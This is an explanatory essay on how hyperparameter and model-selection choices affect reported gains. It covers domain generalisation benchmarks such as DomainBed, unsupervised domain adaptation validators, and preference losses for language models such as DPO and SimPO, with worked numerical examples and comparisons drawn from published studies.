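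The small validation sets may be partly responsible. A dataset with 1,000 rows leaves 135 for validation, so accuracy moves in steps of 0.7 points and can easily stay level for 20 epochs while the network is still improving, and the stopping rule counts a tie as no improvement. A patience of 20 is also very short for runs of up to 20,000 epochs, and Apicella and colleagues tried no other value. They measure gaps from the best test score of the run, which is the highest of many noisy readings, so gaps of 1% or 2% may be little more than test-set luck. Gaps of 20% or 40% are far too large for luck to explain.

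## Validation when the test data come from a different source

A validation set, however large, helps to choose a model only if its images resemble those the model will be used on. Some losses are designed for cases where they don't. For example, a hospital might want to use a chest X-ray classifier trained on images from three other hospitals. Researchers call each source of data a domain, and domain generalisation is the task of predicting well on a domain not used in training.

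When a classifier is trained on images from three hospitals, held-out images from those hospitals show how well it works there, but not whether a new loss helps at a fourth. Choosing hyperparameters for the fourth hospital requires an assumption about how its data relate to the training data, and different assumptions can lead to different models. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) therefore treats the selection rule as part of the method and calls an algorithm without a selection rule incomplete. The paper also introduces DomainBed, a testbed that evaluates every algorithm with the same datasets, hyperparameter search and selection rules.

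### ERM, IRM and CORAL

The baseline is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which pools the images from all the training domains and minimises the average loss, here cross-entropy. ERM ignores which domain an image came from, whereas the losses compared with it add a term that uses this information.

CORAL pushes the network to produce similar features in every domain. With μ(d) and C(d) for the mean and covariance matrix of the features from domain d, and the sum running over pairs of training domains:

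CORAL: L = (ERM loss) + γ × Σ [ ‖μ(d) − μ(e)‖² + ‖C(d) − C(e)‖² ]

If photographs and sketches produce features with the same mean and covariance, a classifier that works on both may also work on paintings.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features on which the same final classifier is the best one in every domain. The usual version multiplies the network's raw outputs by a factor w and penalises any slope of a domain's average loss R(d) at w = 1:

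IRM: L = Σ [ R(d) + λ × (dR(d)/dw at w = 1)² ]

A nonzero slope means that the loss in that domain would fall if the network were more confident, or less.

Colored MNIST, a synthetic dataset, shows the effect of the penalty. Its images are handwritten digits coloured red or green, each with one of two labels. In the version that Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) use in *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, the shape of the digit agrees with the label in 75% of images. The colour agrees with the label in 90% of images in one domain, 80% in another and 10% in the third.

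Suppose a researcher trains on the first two domains. A classifier that uses colour and gives its answer a probability of 0.85 has an average cross-entropy of 0.42. One that uses shape and gives its answer a probability of 0.75 has 0.56, so ERM favours colour. But 0.85 is too low for one domain and too high for the other, which gives slopes of −0.087 and +0.087. For shape, both slopes are zero. With λ = 1, the IRM loss is 0.86 for colour and 1.12 for shape. With λ = 100, DomainBed's default, it is 2.35 for colour and still 1.12 for shape. In the third domain, the colour classifier is right 10% of the time and the shape classifier 75%.

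### Three selection rules

Training-domain validation sets aside some images from each training domain, pools them and picks the model with the highest accuracy on the pool. This makes sense if the test images follow a similar distribution to the training images.

Leave-one-domain-out validation trains several models for each hyperparameter setting, leaving a different training domain out each time, and scores each model on the domain left out. The researcher picks the setting with the highest average score and retrains with it on all the training domains. The method assumes that training and test domains are random draws from one population of domains. It needs more computing time, and it judges settings by models trained on one domain fewer than the final model.

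The test-domain oracle picks the model with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the test domain. Someone facing a truly new domain would not have these labels, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't accept the oracle as a valid benchmark method. They include it to see how much accuracy could improve with better model selection. To limit access to test data, they score each hyperparameter setting only once, at the final checkpoint.

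In the Colored MNIST example, with the third domain hidden, the two classifiers would get these accuracies:

| Classifier | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes by colour | 85% | 85% | 10% |
| Goes by shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Only the oracle rule selects the shape classifier, so a researcher using either of the other rules could train IRM with a suitable λ and then discard the resulting model.

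### Nine algorithms on seven datasets

DomainBed holds out each domain of a dataset in turn and trains on the rest. For each algorithm and held-out domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran a random search of 20 trials. On the five datasets of realistic images, every algorithm used the same augmentation and a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. On the two MNIST datasets, every algorithm used a small network and no augmentation.

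They repeated the whole study three times with new hyperparameter draws, initial weights and data splits. Their error bars therefore include variation from the random hyperparameter search, which the intervals in the 2020 metric-learning study left out. They trained 45,900 networks in total. The table gives the average accuracy over the seven datasets.

| Algorithm | What it adds to ERM | Training-domain | Leave-one-out | Oracle |
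|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| IRM | Same best classifier in every domain | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| DRO | More weight on domains with larger errors | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |
| Mixup | Blends of images from different domains | 67.1 | 63.6 | 69.0 |
| MLDG | Meta-learning across domains | 66.8 | 64.2 | 69.1 |
| CORAL | Same feature mean and covariance | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| MMD | Same feature distribution, by another measure | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
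| DANN | Features that hide the domain from a second network | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 |
| C-DANN | The same, separately for each class | 66.1 | 61.1 | 68.7 |

No competing method beats ERM by a full point under any selection rule, but ERM's score changes by 5.1 points between rules. If a paper used the oracle to select models for its new method and training-domain validation for its ERM baseline, each of the eight competing methods would appear to beat ERM, by 1.2 to 2.4 points.

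The averages hide large differences between datasets. The next table compares ERM, IRM and CORAL on each.

| Dataset | Domains | ERM | IRM | CORAL | ERM, oracle | IRM, oracle | CORAL, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 3 colourings | 52.0 | 51.8 | 51.7 | 58.5 | 70.2 | 57.6 |
| Rotated MNIST | 6 angles | 98.0 | 97.9 | 98.1 | 98.1 | 97.9 | 98.2 |
| VLCS | 4 photo collections | 77.4 | 78.1 | 77.7 | 77.8 | 77.1 | 77.8 |
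| PACS | Art, cartoons, photos, sketches | 85.7 | 84.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 84.6 | 86.9 |
| Office-Home | Art, clip art, products, photos | 67.5 | 66.6 | 68.6 | 67.1 | 67.2 | 68.6 |
| TerraIncognita | Wildlife cameras at 4 places | 47.2 | 47.9 | 46.4 | 52.7 | 50.9 | 52.6 |
| DomainNet | 6 styles of image | 41.2 | 35.7 | 41.8 | 41.6 | 36.0 | 42.1 |

On Colored MNIST, IRM leads ERM by 11.7 points with oracle selection and trails it slightly with training-domain validation. The loss can do what its designers intended, but training-domain validation doesn't identify the λ that achieves this. Colored MNIST also accounts for IRM's 0.3-point lead in the oracle averages, since IRM trails ERM by an average of 1.8 points on the other six datasets.

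Colored MNIST also explains most of ERM's low average under leave-one-domain-out validation. ERM's accuracy there drops from 52.0% to 34.2%, well below the 50% that guessing would get. A likely reason is that this rule can favour settings under which the network learns almost nothing. When the hidden domain is the one with 90% agreement, a model that relies on colour gets about 10% if it is trained on the 80% domain and scored on the 10% domain, and about 20% the other way round. A model that guesses gets 50% in both cases. MMD's 0.9-point lead under this rule comes from the same dataset, where its accuracy of 42.6% is also worse than guessing.

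The published version, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021), reaches the same conclusion with 14 algorithms and 58,000 models. No improvement over ERM was statistically significant at the 5% level, and running more than 20 trials did not change the results much. One explanation for the many ties is that most of the other algorithms reduce to ERM when the weight on their extra term is near zero.

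By that logic, IRM should not score 5.5 points below ERM on DomainNet. The 2020 search sampled λ log-uniformly between 0.1 and 100,000, so only about one trial in six used a value below 1. A range that included smaller values might have closed the gap, so IRM's low score on DomainNet is weak evidence against the loss itself.

### Pretrained networks and later methods

DomainBed's ERM also beat the best published scores on average. Across four datasets, the published version gives ERM 81.9, against 81.6 for the best competitor on each dataset, although ERM was 2.3 points behind on PACS. This comparison may favour ERM, which had a large pretrained network and strong augmentation, while some older methods had used a ResNet-18. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz accept this and say that their result does not refute the earlier work. These differences do not explain the ties within DomainBed, where every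 algorithm had the same network and augmentation.

Pretraining raises a harder problem, because it may already have exposed the network to the hidden domain. ERM scores 97.8% on the photographs in PACS after training on art, cartoons and sketches, but its starting weights were trained on a million ImageNet photographs. *ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2023) searched for benchmark images in LAION-400M, a collection of web images typical of those used to pretrain large models. In samples of 200 images per dataset, it found near-exact copies of 8% of Office-Home, 9% of PACS and 7.5% of DomainNet. CLIP, pretrained on web images, scored 96.1% on PACS with no further training, and fine-tuning it on the other domains raised this only to 96.2%. On FMOW, a satellite-image dataset with no copies in the sample, fine-tuning raised CLIP's score from 19.7% to 48.2%.

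Several later methods beat the DomainBed baseline. Teterwak and colleagues list the scores on the five non-MNIST datasets, where ERM averages 64.2. SWAD, which averages the network's weights over part of training, reaches 66.9. MIRO, which adds a loss that keeps the features close to the pretrained ones, reaches 65.9 alone and 68.1 with SWAD. DIWA, which averages the weights of many separately trained networks, reaches 68.0.

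ERM++ improves ERM without adding any loss. It starts from better weights, trains until validation accuracy stops rising, retrains with the validation images included, and averages the weights over training. It scored 68.9, or 65.9 without weight averaging. Adding DIWA improved the old ERM by 3.8 points but improved ERM++ by only 0.4. MIRO's gain fell from 1.7 points to 0.5.

ERM++ has an advantage in this comparison too, because the older methods started from older weights. Without the better weights it scores 67.6, slightly below DIWA and the combination of MIRO and SWAD. The average for ERM++ ranged from 62.3 to 68.4 across four sets of ResNet-50 weights, all pretrained on ImageNet. The set with the lowest average was among the most accurate on ImageNet.

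Results outside DomainBed are similar. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) compared eight algorithms, including ERM, on chest X-rays from four sites and intensive-care records from four regions. None of the other algorithms consistently beat ERM on the X-rays. Some did slightly better on the intensive-care data, but only after the researchers had added a strong misleading correlation.

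*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) calls the strength of empirical risk minimisation (ERM) a persistent puzzle. Researchers also still use the same protocol. For example, *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) tests a new optimiser on DomainBed with a pretrained ResNet-50 and training-domain validation.

### Attempts at a better rule

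Training-domain validation rests on a theory that bounds the error on a new domain by the error on the training domains plus a measure of how much the domains differ. Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, found that this theory does not tightly explain how well ERM does on new domains. Better selection rules could therefore exist, and the oracle's scores suggest they would improve results by a point or two.

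Validation can reward consistency across domains. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization* (2025) gives an example with two classifiers. One has an error of 0.3 in every domain, and the other has no errors in half of the domains and an error of 0.5 in the rest. ERM picks the second because its average error is 0.25, although with two classes it does no better than chance in half of the domains. Subtracting the standard deviation across domains from the average accuracy, in percentage points, gives 70 for the first classifier and 75 − 25 = 50 for the second, so the first is chosen instead.

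Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tested a rule of this kind. For each hidden domain, the rule started with 64 hyperparameter settings, kept the 16 with the best training-domain validation accuracy, and chose the one of those with the highest leave-one-domain-out score (the average minus the standard deviation). Zaveri designed the rule using test results on VLCS and Office-Home, then froze it before running it on TerraIncognita and SVIRO, a set of car-interior images from ten car models.

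The frozen rule scored 0.44 points higher than plain training-domain validation on TerraIncognita and 0.25 points lower on SVIRO. The average gain was 0.10 points, with a 95% interval from −0.69 to +0.96, and the rule won on five hidden domains and lost on nine. Changes on individual domains ranged from −4.3 to +2.7 points. The networks were small and had only 200 updates each, so longer training might give a different result. Testing a frozen rule on new benchmarks is still a useful design, because a selection rule can overfit the benchmarks it was developed on.

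Li and colleagues changed the validation images instead of the formula. They first trained a network to predict an image's domain from the image and its label, which forces it to represent whatever differs between domains, such as colour. For each validation image, they then added the most similar image by this representation that has a different label. In Colored MNIST, a red digit with one label is paired with a red digit with the other label, so a classifier that relies on colour scores 50% and one that relies on shape still scores about 75%. When they balanced the training batches in the same way, ERM reached 71.2% on Colored MNIST without access to the test domain; the best possible score is 75%. The method works only if the features that differ between domains are the misleading ones.

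Zhang and colleagues tried validating on an extra domain whose misleading correlation falls between those of the training and test domains. This is realistic if a developer can get labels from one site that resembles the target. Even a good accuracy estimate may not be enough to choose between checkpoints. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) reports that checkpoints with similar validation accuracy can differ in how good their predicted probabilities are on the new domain.

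### Domain adaptation without target labels

In unsupervised domain adaptation, a network trains on labelled images from a source domain, such as photographs, and unlabelled images from a target domain, such as drawings. Researchers cannot measure accuracy on the drawings, so they have to choose hyperparameters and checkpoints using a score that needs no target labels.

The simplest such score is accuracy on held-out source images. Another is the entropy H of the predictions on target images, which is low when the network is confident. A network that puts every image in the same class with full confidence gets a perfect entropy score. The information maximisation score (IM) corrects for this. With p for the predicted probabilities of one image:

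IM = H(average of p over all images) − average of H(p)

With two images, one from each of two classes, IM is ln 2 − 0 = 0.69 if the network confidently classifies both correctly. If it puts both in the first class, IM is 0. If it confidently swaps the two classes, IM is still 0.69, but the accuracy is zero. A label-free score can measure whether predictions resemble those of a good classifier, but not whether they are correct.

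*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2021), by the same team as the metric-learning re-run, covers 49 conference papers from this field, 35 of which had released code. In 30 of the 35, the code selected models by accuracy on the full set of target labels. Six papers reported using a label-free score, but the code for five of them used the target labels.

They then re-ran methods from 20 papers, with 100 random trials per method and task, and used target labels to select every method's models. The table gives the gap between the best method and two baselines, on the task where the gap was largest. The baselines are a network trained only on source images and DANN, trained here on labelled source and unlabelled target images.

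| Gap to | Office31, 2021 papers | Office31, re-run | Office-Home, 2021 papers | Office-Home, re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only network | 26.5 | 16.4 | 32.5 | 12.7 |
| DANN | 15.7 | 5.6 | 20.3 | 7.9 |

Selecting models without labels lowered accuracy by more than many of these gaps. In Office-Home's art-to-product task, the best model in the IM search reached 73.8% accuracy, but the one with the highest IM score reached 57.5%. Discarding models that had lost accuracy on the source images raised this to 68.2%. Selecting by soft neighbourhood density, which measures how tightly the target features cluster, gave a model with 1.5% accuracy, which is chance level for 65 classes.

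A larger study by the same authors, *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2022), scored a million checkpoints from ten methods on 31 tasks. One of its new scores, ClassAMI, clusters the features and measures how well the clusters agree with the predicted classes. Even with the most suitable score for each method, the selected models were on average 1.7 to 6.3 points less accurate than those selected with target labels.

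Plain source accuracy was the most suitable score for six of the ten methods. On DomainNet126, a reduced version of DomainNet, selecting by source accuracy meant keeping the unadapted network on almost every task, because adaptation slightly lowers source accuracy. DANN gained an average of 6.9 points there when selected with target labels and nothing when selected by source accuracy. MCC, a loss that discourages the network from confusing classes, gained 11.3 points with target labels and 10.6 with ClassAMI. The gap between MCC and DANN is therefore 4.4 points when both are selected with target labels, but 10.6 points when MCC is selected by ClassAMI and DANN by source accuracy.

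The larger gap is closer to what a user without labels would see, but it may be too favourable to MCC. Each method was paired with its score using target accuracies on the same groups of tasks, so the pairing would need a test on new datasets, as in Zaveri's design. Some scores are also training losses, as *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (2023) points out for IM and entropy. A method that trains on IM will tend to score well on IM whether or not it classifies the target images better, so comparing methods by IM would favour it.

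## Preference losses for language models

Most requests that users make to language models have no reference answer to grade against. Researchers usually have another model judge the responses, so the training loss, the validation metric and the final score can all measure different things.

For each prompt x, a preference training dataset contains an answer y⁺ that a person or model preferred and an answer y⁻ that they rejected. The model being trained has normally already gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to imitate example answers. Preference training then makes answers like the preferred ones more likely.

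A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The logarithm of the answer's probability, ln π(y), is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. Every token adds a negative number, so longer answers tend to have lower totals.

### DPO, SimPO and two variants

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, compares the model in training, π, with a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the SFT model:

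Δ = ln π(y⁺) − ln π(y⁻)

Δ(ref) = ln π(ref)(y⁺) − ln π(ref)(y⁻)

L = −ln σ(β(Δ − Δ(ref))), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The invented pair below shows how β works.

| Answer | Tokens | Log-probability before training | Log-probability after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 100 | −120 | −100 |
| Rejected | 50 | −60 | −70 |

Before training, Δ and Δ(ref) are both −60, so the loss is ln 2, or 0.69, for any β. After training, Δ is −30, so Δ − Δ(ref) is 30. The same trained model has a loss of 0.05 with β = 0.1 and 0.55 with β = 0.01.

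β also determines how long a pair keeps influencing training. The pair's weight in the gradient is σ(−β(Δ − Δ(ref))), which starts at 0.5. After training it is 0.05 with β = 0.1 and 0.43 with β = 0.01. A large β therefore keeps the model close to the reference, because each pair stops mattering after a small change.

SimPO (2024) removes the reference model, divides each log-probability by the answer's length |y|, and adds a margin γ:

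L = −ln σ(β × [ln π(y⁺)/|y⁺| − ln π(y⁻)/|y⁻|] − γ)

In the example, both answers start with an average log-probability of −1.2 per token. The preferred answer ends at −1.0 and the rejected one at −1.4, a gap of 0.4. With β = 2.5 and γ = 1.2, the loss falls from 1.46 to 0.80. A pair's weight drops to one half when the gap reaches γ/β, here 0.48, so the effect of γ depends on β.

In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose HyPO, a version of DPO that replaces Δ(ref) with zero when the reference model favours the rejected answer. In their example, β is 1, Δ(ref) is −3 and Δ is −1, so the model still favours the rejected answer. DPO gives this pair a weight of 0.12 because the model has already improved on the reference, while HyPO gives it 0.73.

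Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *SimPER*, removed the hyperparameters from the loss altogether:

L = −exp(ln π(y⁺)/|y⁺|) + exp(ln π(y⁻)/|y⁻|)

By their count, the DPO loss has one hyperparameter, SimPO has two, and KTO, another widely used loss, has three. SimPER has none. Its learning rate still has to be tuned, but giving each loss the same number of tuning trials would favour SimPER over KTO.

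### One value of β for every loss

*Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares its method, MC-PO, with ten existing losses. MC-PO uses the DPO formula, but it samples the rejected answer from several candidates, favoring those with a high probability under the current model relative to the reference model. Every loss used a batch size of 128, two epochs and three seeds. The paper lists seven learning rates for the search, but one appears twice, so six are distinct.

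The other settings were the same for all methods, with β at 0.01 in every loss that contained it and γ at 10 in both SimPO and CPO, a related loss. The comparison is fair in that the settings are shared, but β's role differs between the formulas.

| Loss | What β does | Effect of β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Multiplies the change in the gap between whole-answer log-probabilities | A change of 100 lowers a pair's weight from 0.50 to 0.27 |
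| SimPO | Multiplies the gap between average log-probabilities per token | With γ = 10, the weight falls to one half at a gap of 1,000 |
| SPPO | Sets a target of ±0.5/β for the change in each answer's log-probability | The targets are +50 and −50 |

Average log-probabilities per token are usually around −1, so the gap cannot realistically reach 1,000. If the runs followed the printed formula, the weight of every pair stayed at almost exactly 1 and the SimPO loss was almost linear, L ≈ 10 − 0.01 × gap. A pair the model already separates well would then count as much in training as one it gets wrong. An optimiser such as Adam, which rescales small gradients, can still train a model with this loss, but the result would be weak evidence of how SimPO performs with its usual settings.

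The table gives the win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 prompts on which a judge model compares each answer with one from GPT-4. The figures are means and standard deviations over the three seeds.

| Loss | Mistral-7B-SFT | Llama-3.1-8B-SFT | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.1 ± 6.8 | 33.7 ± 2.5 | 64.2 ± 1.0 |
| SimPO | 18.6 ± 2.6 | 33.7 ± 1.4 | 54.3 ± 1.5 |
| CPO | 24.3 ± 0.4 | 29.1 ± 1.0 | 65.3 ± 0.5 |
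| MC-PO | 30.9 ± 0.9 | 35.8 ± 0.3 | 66.9 ± 0.7 |

The comparison between DPO and MC-PO is sounder than the one with SimPO, because β multiplies the same quantity in both losses. MC-PO leads by 5.8 points on Mistral, but DPO's scores vary so much between seeds that this lead has a standard error of about 4 points.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether MC-PO outperforms DPO only because it has several rejected answers to choose from. They trained DPO on pairs made from all of the rejected answers, which took four times as long. On Llama-3.1-8B-SFT, this raised DPO's win rate from 33.7 to 34.2, still below MC-PO's 35.8.

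### A separate search for each loss

Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, tuned each loss over its own ranges. In the first stage they fixed the learning rate at 6 × 10⁻⁷ and tried seven values of β between 0.005 and 1 for DPO. For SimPO they tried β = 2.0 and 2.5 with six values of γ between 0.3 and 1.6. In the second stage they tried four more learning rates with each of the two best settings for each loss, for a total of 15 trials for DPO and up to 20 for SimPO.

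A shared β would have been unsuitable, since DPO did best with β between 0.005 and 0.05, while SimPO on all four starting models did best with 2.5. Some of the search ranges were probably too narrow. The best β was the lowest value tried for DPO on both base models and the highest tried for SimPO, so either loss might have scored higher with a wider search.

Pan and colleagues' method first trains a model with DPO or SimPO, then runs DPO from the original SFT model, using the first trained model as the reference. On average this raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.5 points. Because this method trains twice, they also compared it with two epochs of ordinary DPO. On Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, DPO scored 36.3 after one epoch and 35.2 after two, while the two-step method scored 39.3.

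This control equalises the training time but not the tuning. One search produced the reference model, and the second model then got its own search. A tuning curve for each method, counting the first search, would show whether the gain remains at an equal total budget.

### Why the best β and γ depend on the data

In *ξ-DPO*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Pythia-2.8B with SimPO on low-gap preference data, where the preferred and rejected answers get similar scores, and on high-gap data, where the scores differ clearly. With β = 2 on the low-gap data, lowering γ from 6 to 1 raised the win rate from 3.2% to 49.5%. With β = 10 on the high-gap data, the same change lowered the win rate from 31.5% to 30.2%.

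They attribute the difference to the data, but β changed too. With γ = 6, a pair's weight falls to one half at a gap of 3 per token if β is 2, and at a gap of 0.6 if β is 10. A gap of 3 is a very demanding target, since it means that a typical token in the preferred answer is 20 times as likely as one in the rejected answer. Running both values of β on both datasets would separate the effect of β from that of the data.

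Researchers also disagree about whether β or γ matters more. Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, argue that β only rescales the gradient, so γ mainly determines the end result of training. They rewrite DPO as a SimPO-like loss in which the reference model supplies a different margin, β × Δ(ref), for each pair.

But β also appears inside σ, where it affects how much each pair counts. Leaving out γ, a pair's gradient is proportional to β × σ(−β × gap). If the model favours the preferred answer by 0.5 per token, this product is 0.38 for β = 5 and 0.07 for β = 10. If it favours the rejected answer by 0.5, the product is 4.6 for β = 5 and 9.9 for β = 10. As Fan and colleagues point out, a larger β thus shifts training from pairs the model gets right to pairs it gets wrong. How useful that is depends on the mix of pairs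 in the dataset.

Fan and colleagues' own loss replaces β and γ with one parameter, ξ, which is a target for the ratio of the gap to the sum of the two averages. In the worked pair, this ratio is 0.4/2.4, or about 0.17. They set ξ from the distribution of this ratio before training, at roughly the 90th to 95th percentile for low-gap data and the 97th to 99.9th for high-gap data. A researcher still has to decide whether their data is low-gap or high-gap.

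### How DPO's best settings change with model size

Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (October 2026) published a much larger map of DPO's settings in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*. They trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on about 259,000 preference pairs. They tried the same nine settings at every size, combining learning rates of 1, 2 and 4 × 10⁻⁶ with β values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. They then added settings for each size where better results seemed likely, for a total of 70.

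They scored every model on eleven benchmarks. Four are chat benchmarks, in which a judge model compares answers, and seven are static benchmarks, such as school mathematics, with fixed scoring rules. They standardised the scores on each benchmark, then averaged them into a chat score, a static score and an overall score.

For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst settings were 295 Elo points apart. Elo is a rating computed from pairwise comparisons, and a gap of this size means the better model wins about 84.5% of the time. DPO gained 176 points over the SFT model, and the worst settings left the model with a lower rating than it started with.

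The table gives the best learning rate for each size and the rank correlation between validation loss and overall score. Validation loss is the DPO loss on 1,300 held-out pairs. A positive correlation means that a lower loss goes with a higher score.

| Parameters (billions) | Best learning rate, chat (× 10⁻⁶) | Best learning rate, static (× 10⁻⁶) | Correlation, all settings | Correlation, comparing only equal β |
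|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 8 | 4 | −0.48 | −0.67 |
| 1.7 | 4 | 8 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 14 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.67 |

The best learning rate for chat fell twentyfold between the smallest model and the three largest, while the best rate for the static benchmarks showed no such trend. Several of the best rates, including those for chat at 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, were at the edge of the tested range, so the true best rates may lie outside it.

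Settings often failed to transfer between model sizes or datasets. Of the nine shared settings, the best overall for the 1.7-billion-parameter model was almost the worst for the 4-billion-parameter model. At 8 and 14 billion parameters, the best of the nine on the main dataset was the worst on UltraFeedback, the dataset that Pan and colleagues used for their base models. A DPO baseline with settings copied from another paper can therefore be very weak, even if that paper tuned them carefully.

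### Choosing settings without a reliable validation loss

Mahadik and colleagues used regret to evaluate choosing settings by validation loss. Regret is 0 for the best setting in the grid and 1 for the worst. The setting with the lowest validation loss had an average regret of 0.62 on the chat score and 0.50 on the static score. For the smallest model, that setting had the worst chat score in the grid.

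Part of the problem is that β changes the loss directly, as in the worked pair, where one model had a loss of 0.05 or 0.55 depending on β. For this reason alone, a search that picks the lowest loss will tend to prefer a larger β. Comparing only settings with the same β avoids this, but the correlation still varied from strongly negative to strongly positive (last column of the table). This is probably also because the validation loss depends on the probabilities of answers already in the dataset, while a judge scores answers the model writes. Liao and colleagues saw the same mismatch in Mistral-7B. Validation results were similar across settings, but scores on the chat benchmark MT-Bench varied sharply, and some values of β left the model below its starting point.

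Validation loss was more useful in an earlier search by Mahadik and colleagues, which ran 20 trials per model size with validation loss as the target. On average, validation loss had a correlation of 0.67 with the static score and 0.16 with the chat score. The two results are hard to compare because that search used a different SFT recipe and different ranges, but both are evidence against choosing a chat model by validation loss.

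A researcher comparing preference losses should therefore choose each loss's settings with a judge, on prompts that are not in the final benchmark. Choosing them on the benchmark would be test-set feedback. On AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, a win rate of 35% has a standard error of up to 1.7 points. If 15 settings were equally good and their scores had a correlation of 0.6, the best score would still be about 1.8 points too high. This error is not much smaller than the average 2.5-point gain of Pan and colleagues' method.

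Judging every setting takes a lot of resources, but partial runs can narrow the choice. After about 30% of training, the ranking of settings by overall score correlated with the final ranking at 0.63 to 0.90, depending on model size. Mahadik and colleagues tested this only for DPO, and dropping settings early could put a loss that improves late in training at a disadvantage.

The study used one training seed per setting, so some differences between neighbouring settings are noise. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that this noise can be large for DPO.

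### Answer length and the judge

Judge models tend to rate longer answers higher. A loss that makes a model write longer answers can therefore win comparisons without improving the content. AlpacaEval 2 reports a raw win rate and a length-controlled one, which estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. Pan and colleagues report both, along with the average answer length.

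| Starting model | Raw win rate, DPO / SimPO | Length-controlled, DPO / SimPO | Average length, DPO / SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B-Base | 12.0 / 13.1 | 10.5 / 13.1 | 2,042 / 1,950 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 22.2 / 31.9 | 24.8 / 34.7 | 1,778 / 1,836 |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 36.9 / 29.9 | 36.3 / 33.8 | 2,026 / 1,797 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 56.8 / 52.4 | 52.2 / 51.7 | 2,270 / 2,119 |

On the two instruct models, DPO's raw win rate is 7.0 and 4.4 points higher than SimPO's, but its answers are also 13% and 7% longer. With length control, the leads shrink to 2.5 and 0.5 points. Length also inflates the gain from preference training. The SFT version of Qwen2.5-7B-Base wrote answers half as long as the DPO version's, and DPO raised the raw win rate by 15.3 points but the length-controlled win rate by only 6.2.

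SimPO leads on both base models, and Pan and colleagues suggest that length explains this too. They divided the difference in length between the two answers in each pair by the longer length, and the average was 0.47 in the data for the base models and 0.30 and 0.22 in the data for the two instruct models. SimPO's length normalisation has less to correct when the answers are similar in length. But the base and instruct experiments also differ in their starting models and in who wrote the answers, so this explanation needs a direct test.

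Answer length may also matter inside the losses. In the worked pair, the reference model gives both answers a log-probability of −1.2 per token, but Δ(ref) is −60 because the preferred answer is twice as long. HyPO would treat the reference as favouring the wrong answer and give the pair more weight than DPO does. If preferred answers are usually longer, this could push a model towards longer answers. Yuan and colleagues report that HyPO improves on DPO by 41.2% on average across chat benchmarks. Readers would need the answer lengths to interpret this figure. They would also need the baseline scores, because a 41.2% gain is about 4 points on a DPO score of 10.5 and 22 points on a score of 52.2.

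Chen and colleagues instead instructed the judge to ignore length. This may help, but their results table doesn't include the answer lengths needed to check.

A second judge does not solve the problem if it has the same preference for length. Mahadik and colleagues had two judge models score the same answers. For all but the smallest model, the two judges' rankings of the settings by chat score correlated at 0.90 to 0.98. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, however, AlpacaEval's ranking of the settings correlated negatively with those of the other three chat benchmarks (−0.17 to −0.42). Mahadik and colleagues suspect this is because AlpacaEval's judge answers with a single token and gives no reasoning. AlpacaEval is also the only one of the four with length control, so answer length could also explain the difference.

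### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

Researchers also train language models to reason with reinforcement learning. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the correct solutions more likely. Researchers usually claim a gain over the starting model, which is therefore the baseline, and its score depends on how they measure it.

Mahadik and colleagues scored the mathematics benchmark GSM8K with five worked examples in the prompt, no chat formatting, a limit of 1,024 tokens and a strict match on the final answer. They used the same procedure for every model, so the comparison is fair within their study. The same model could score quite differently under other settings, particularly if it writes long solutions or presents its answers in an unexpected format.

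Suppose a starting model solves 60 of 100 problems but gives its answer in the required format in only 45 of them. After training, it solves 62 and always uses the right format. The measured gain is 17 points, of which 2 come from better reasoning and 15 from better formatting. To separate the two, researchers can score the starting model with several prompts and a more lenient checker, or first train it on the format alone.

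Small test sets make scores noisier. The AIME, a mathematics competition that many of these papers use as a benchmark, has 30 problems per year. Suppose a model always solves ten of them, never solves another ten and has an even chance on each of the rest. Random sampling of its answers then gives its score a standard deviation of 5.3 percentage points between runs. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 7.5 points, so a 5-point gain could easily be luck.

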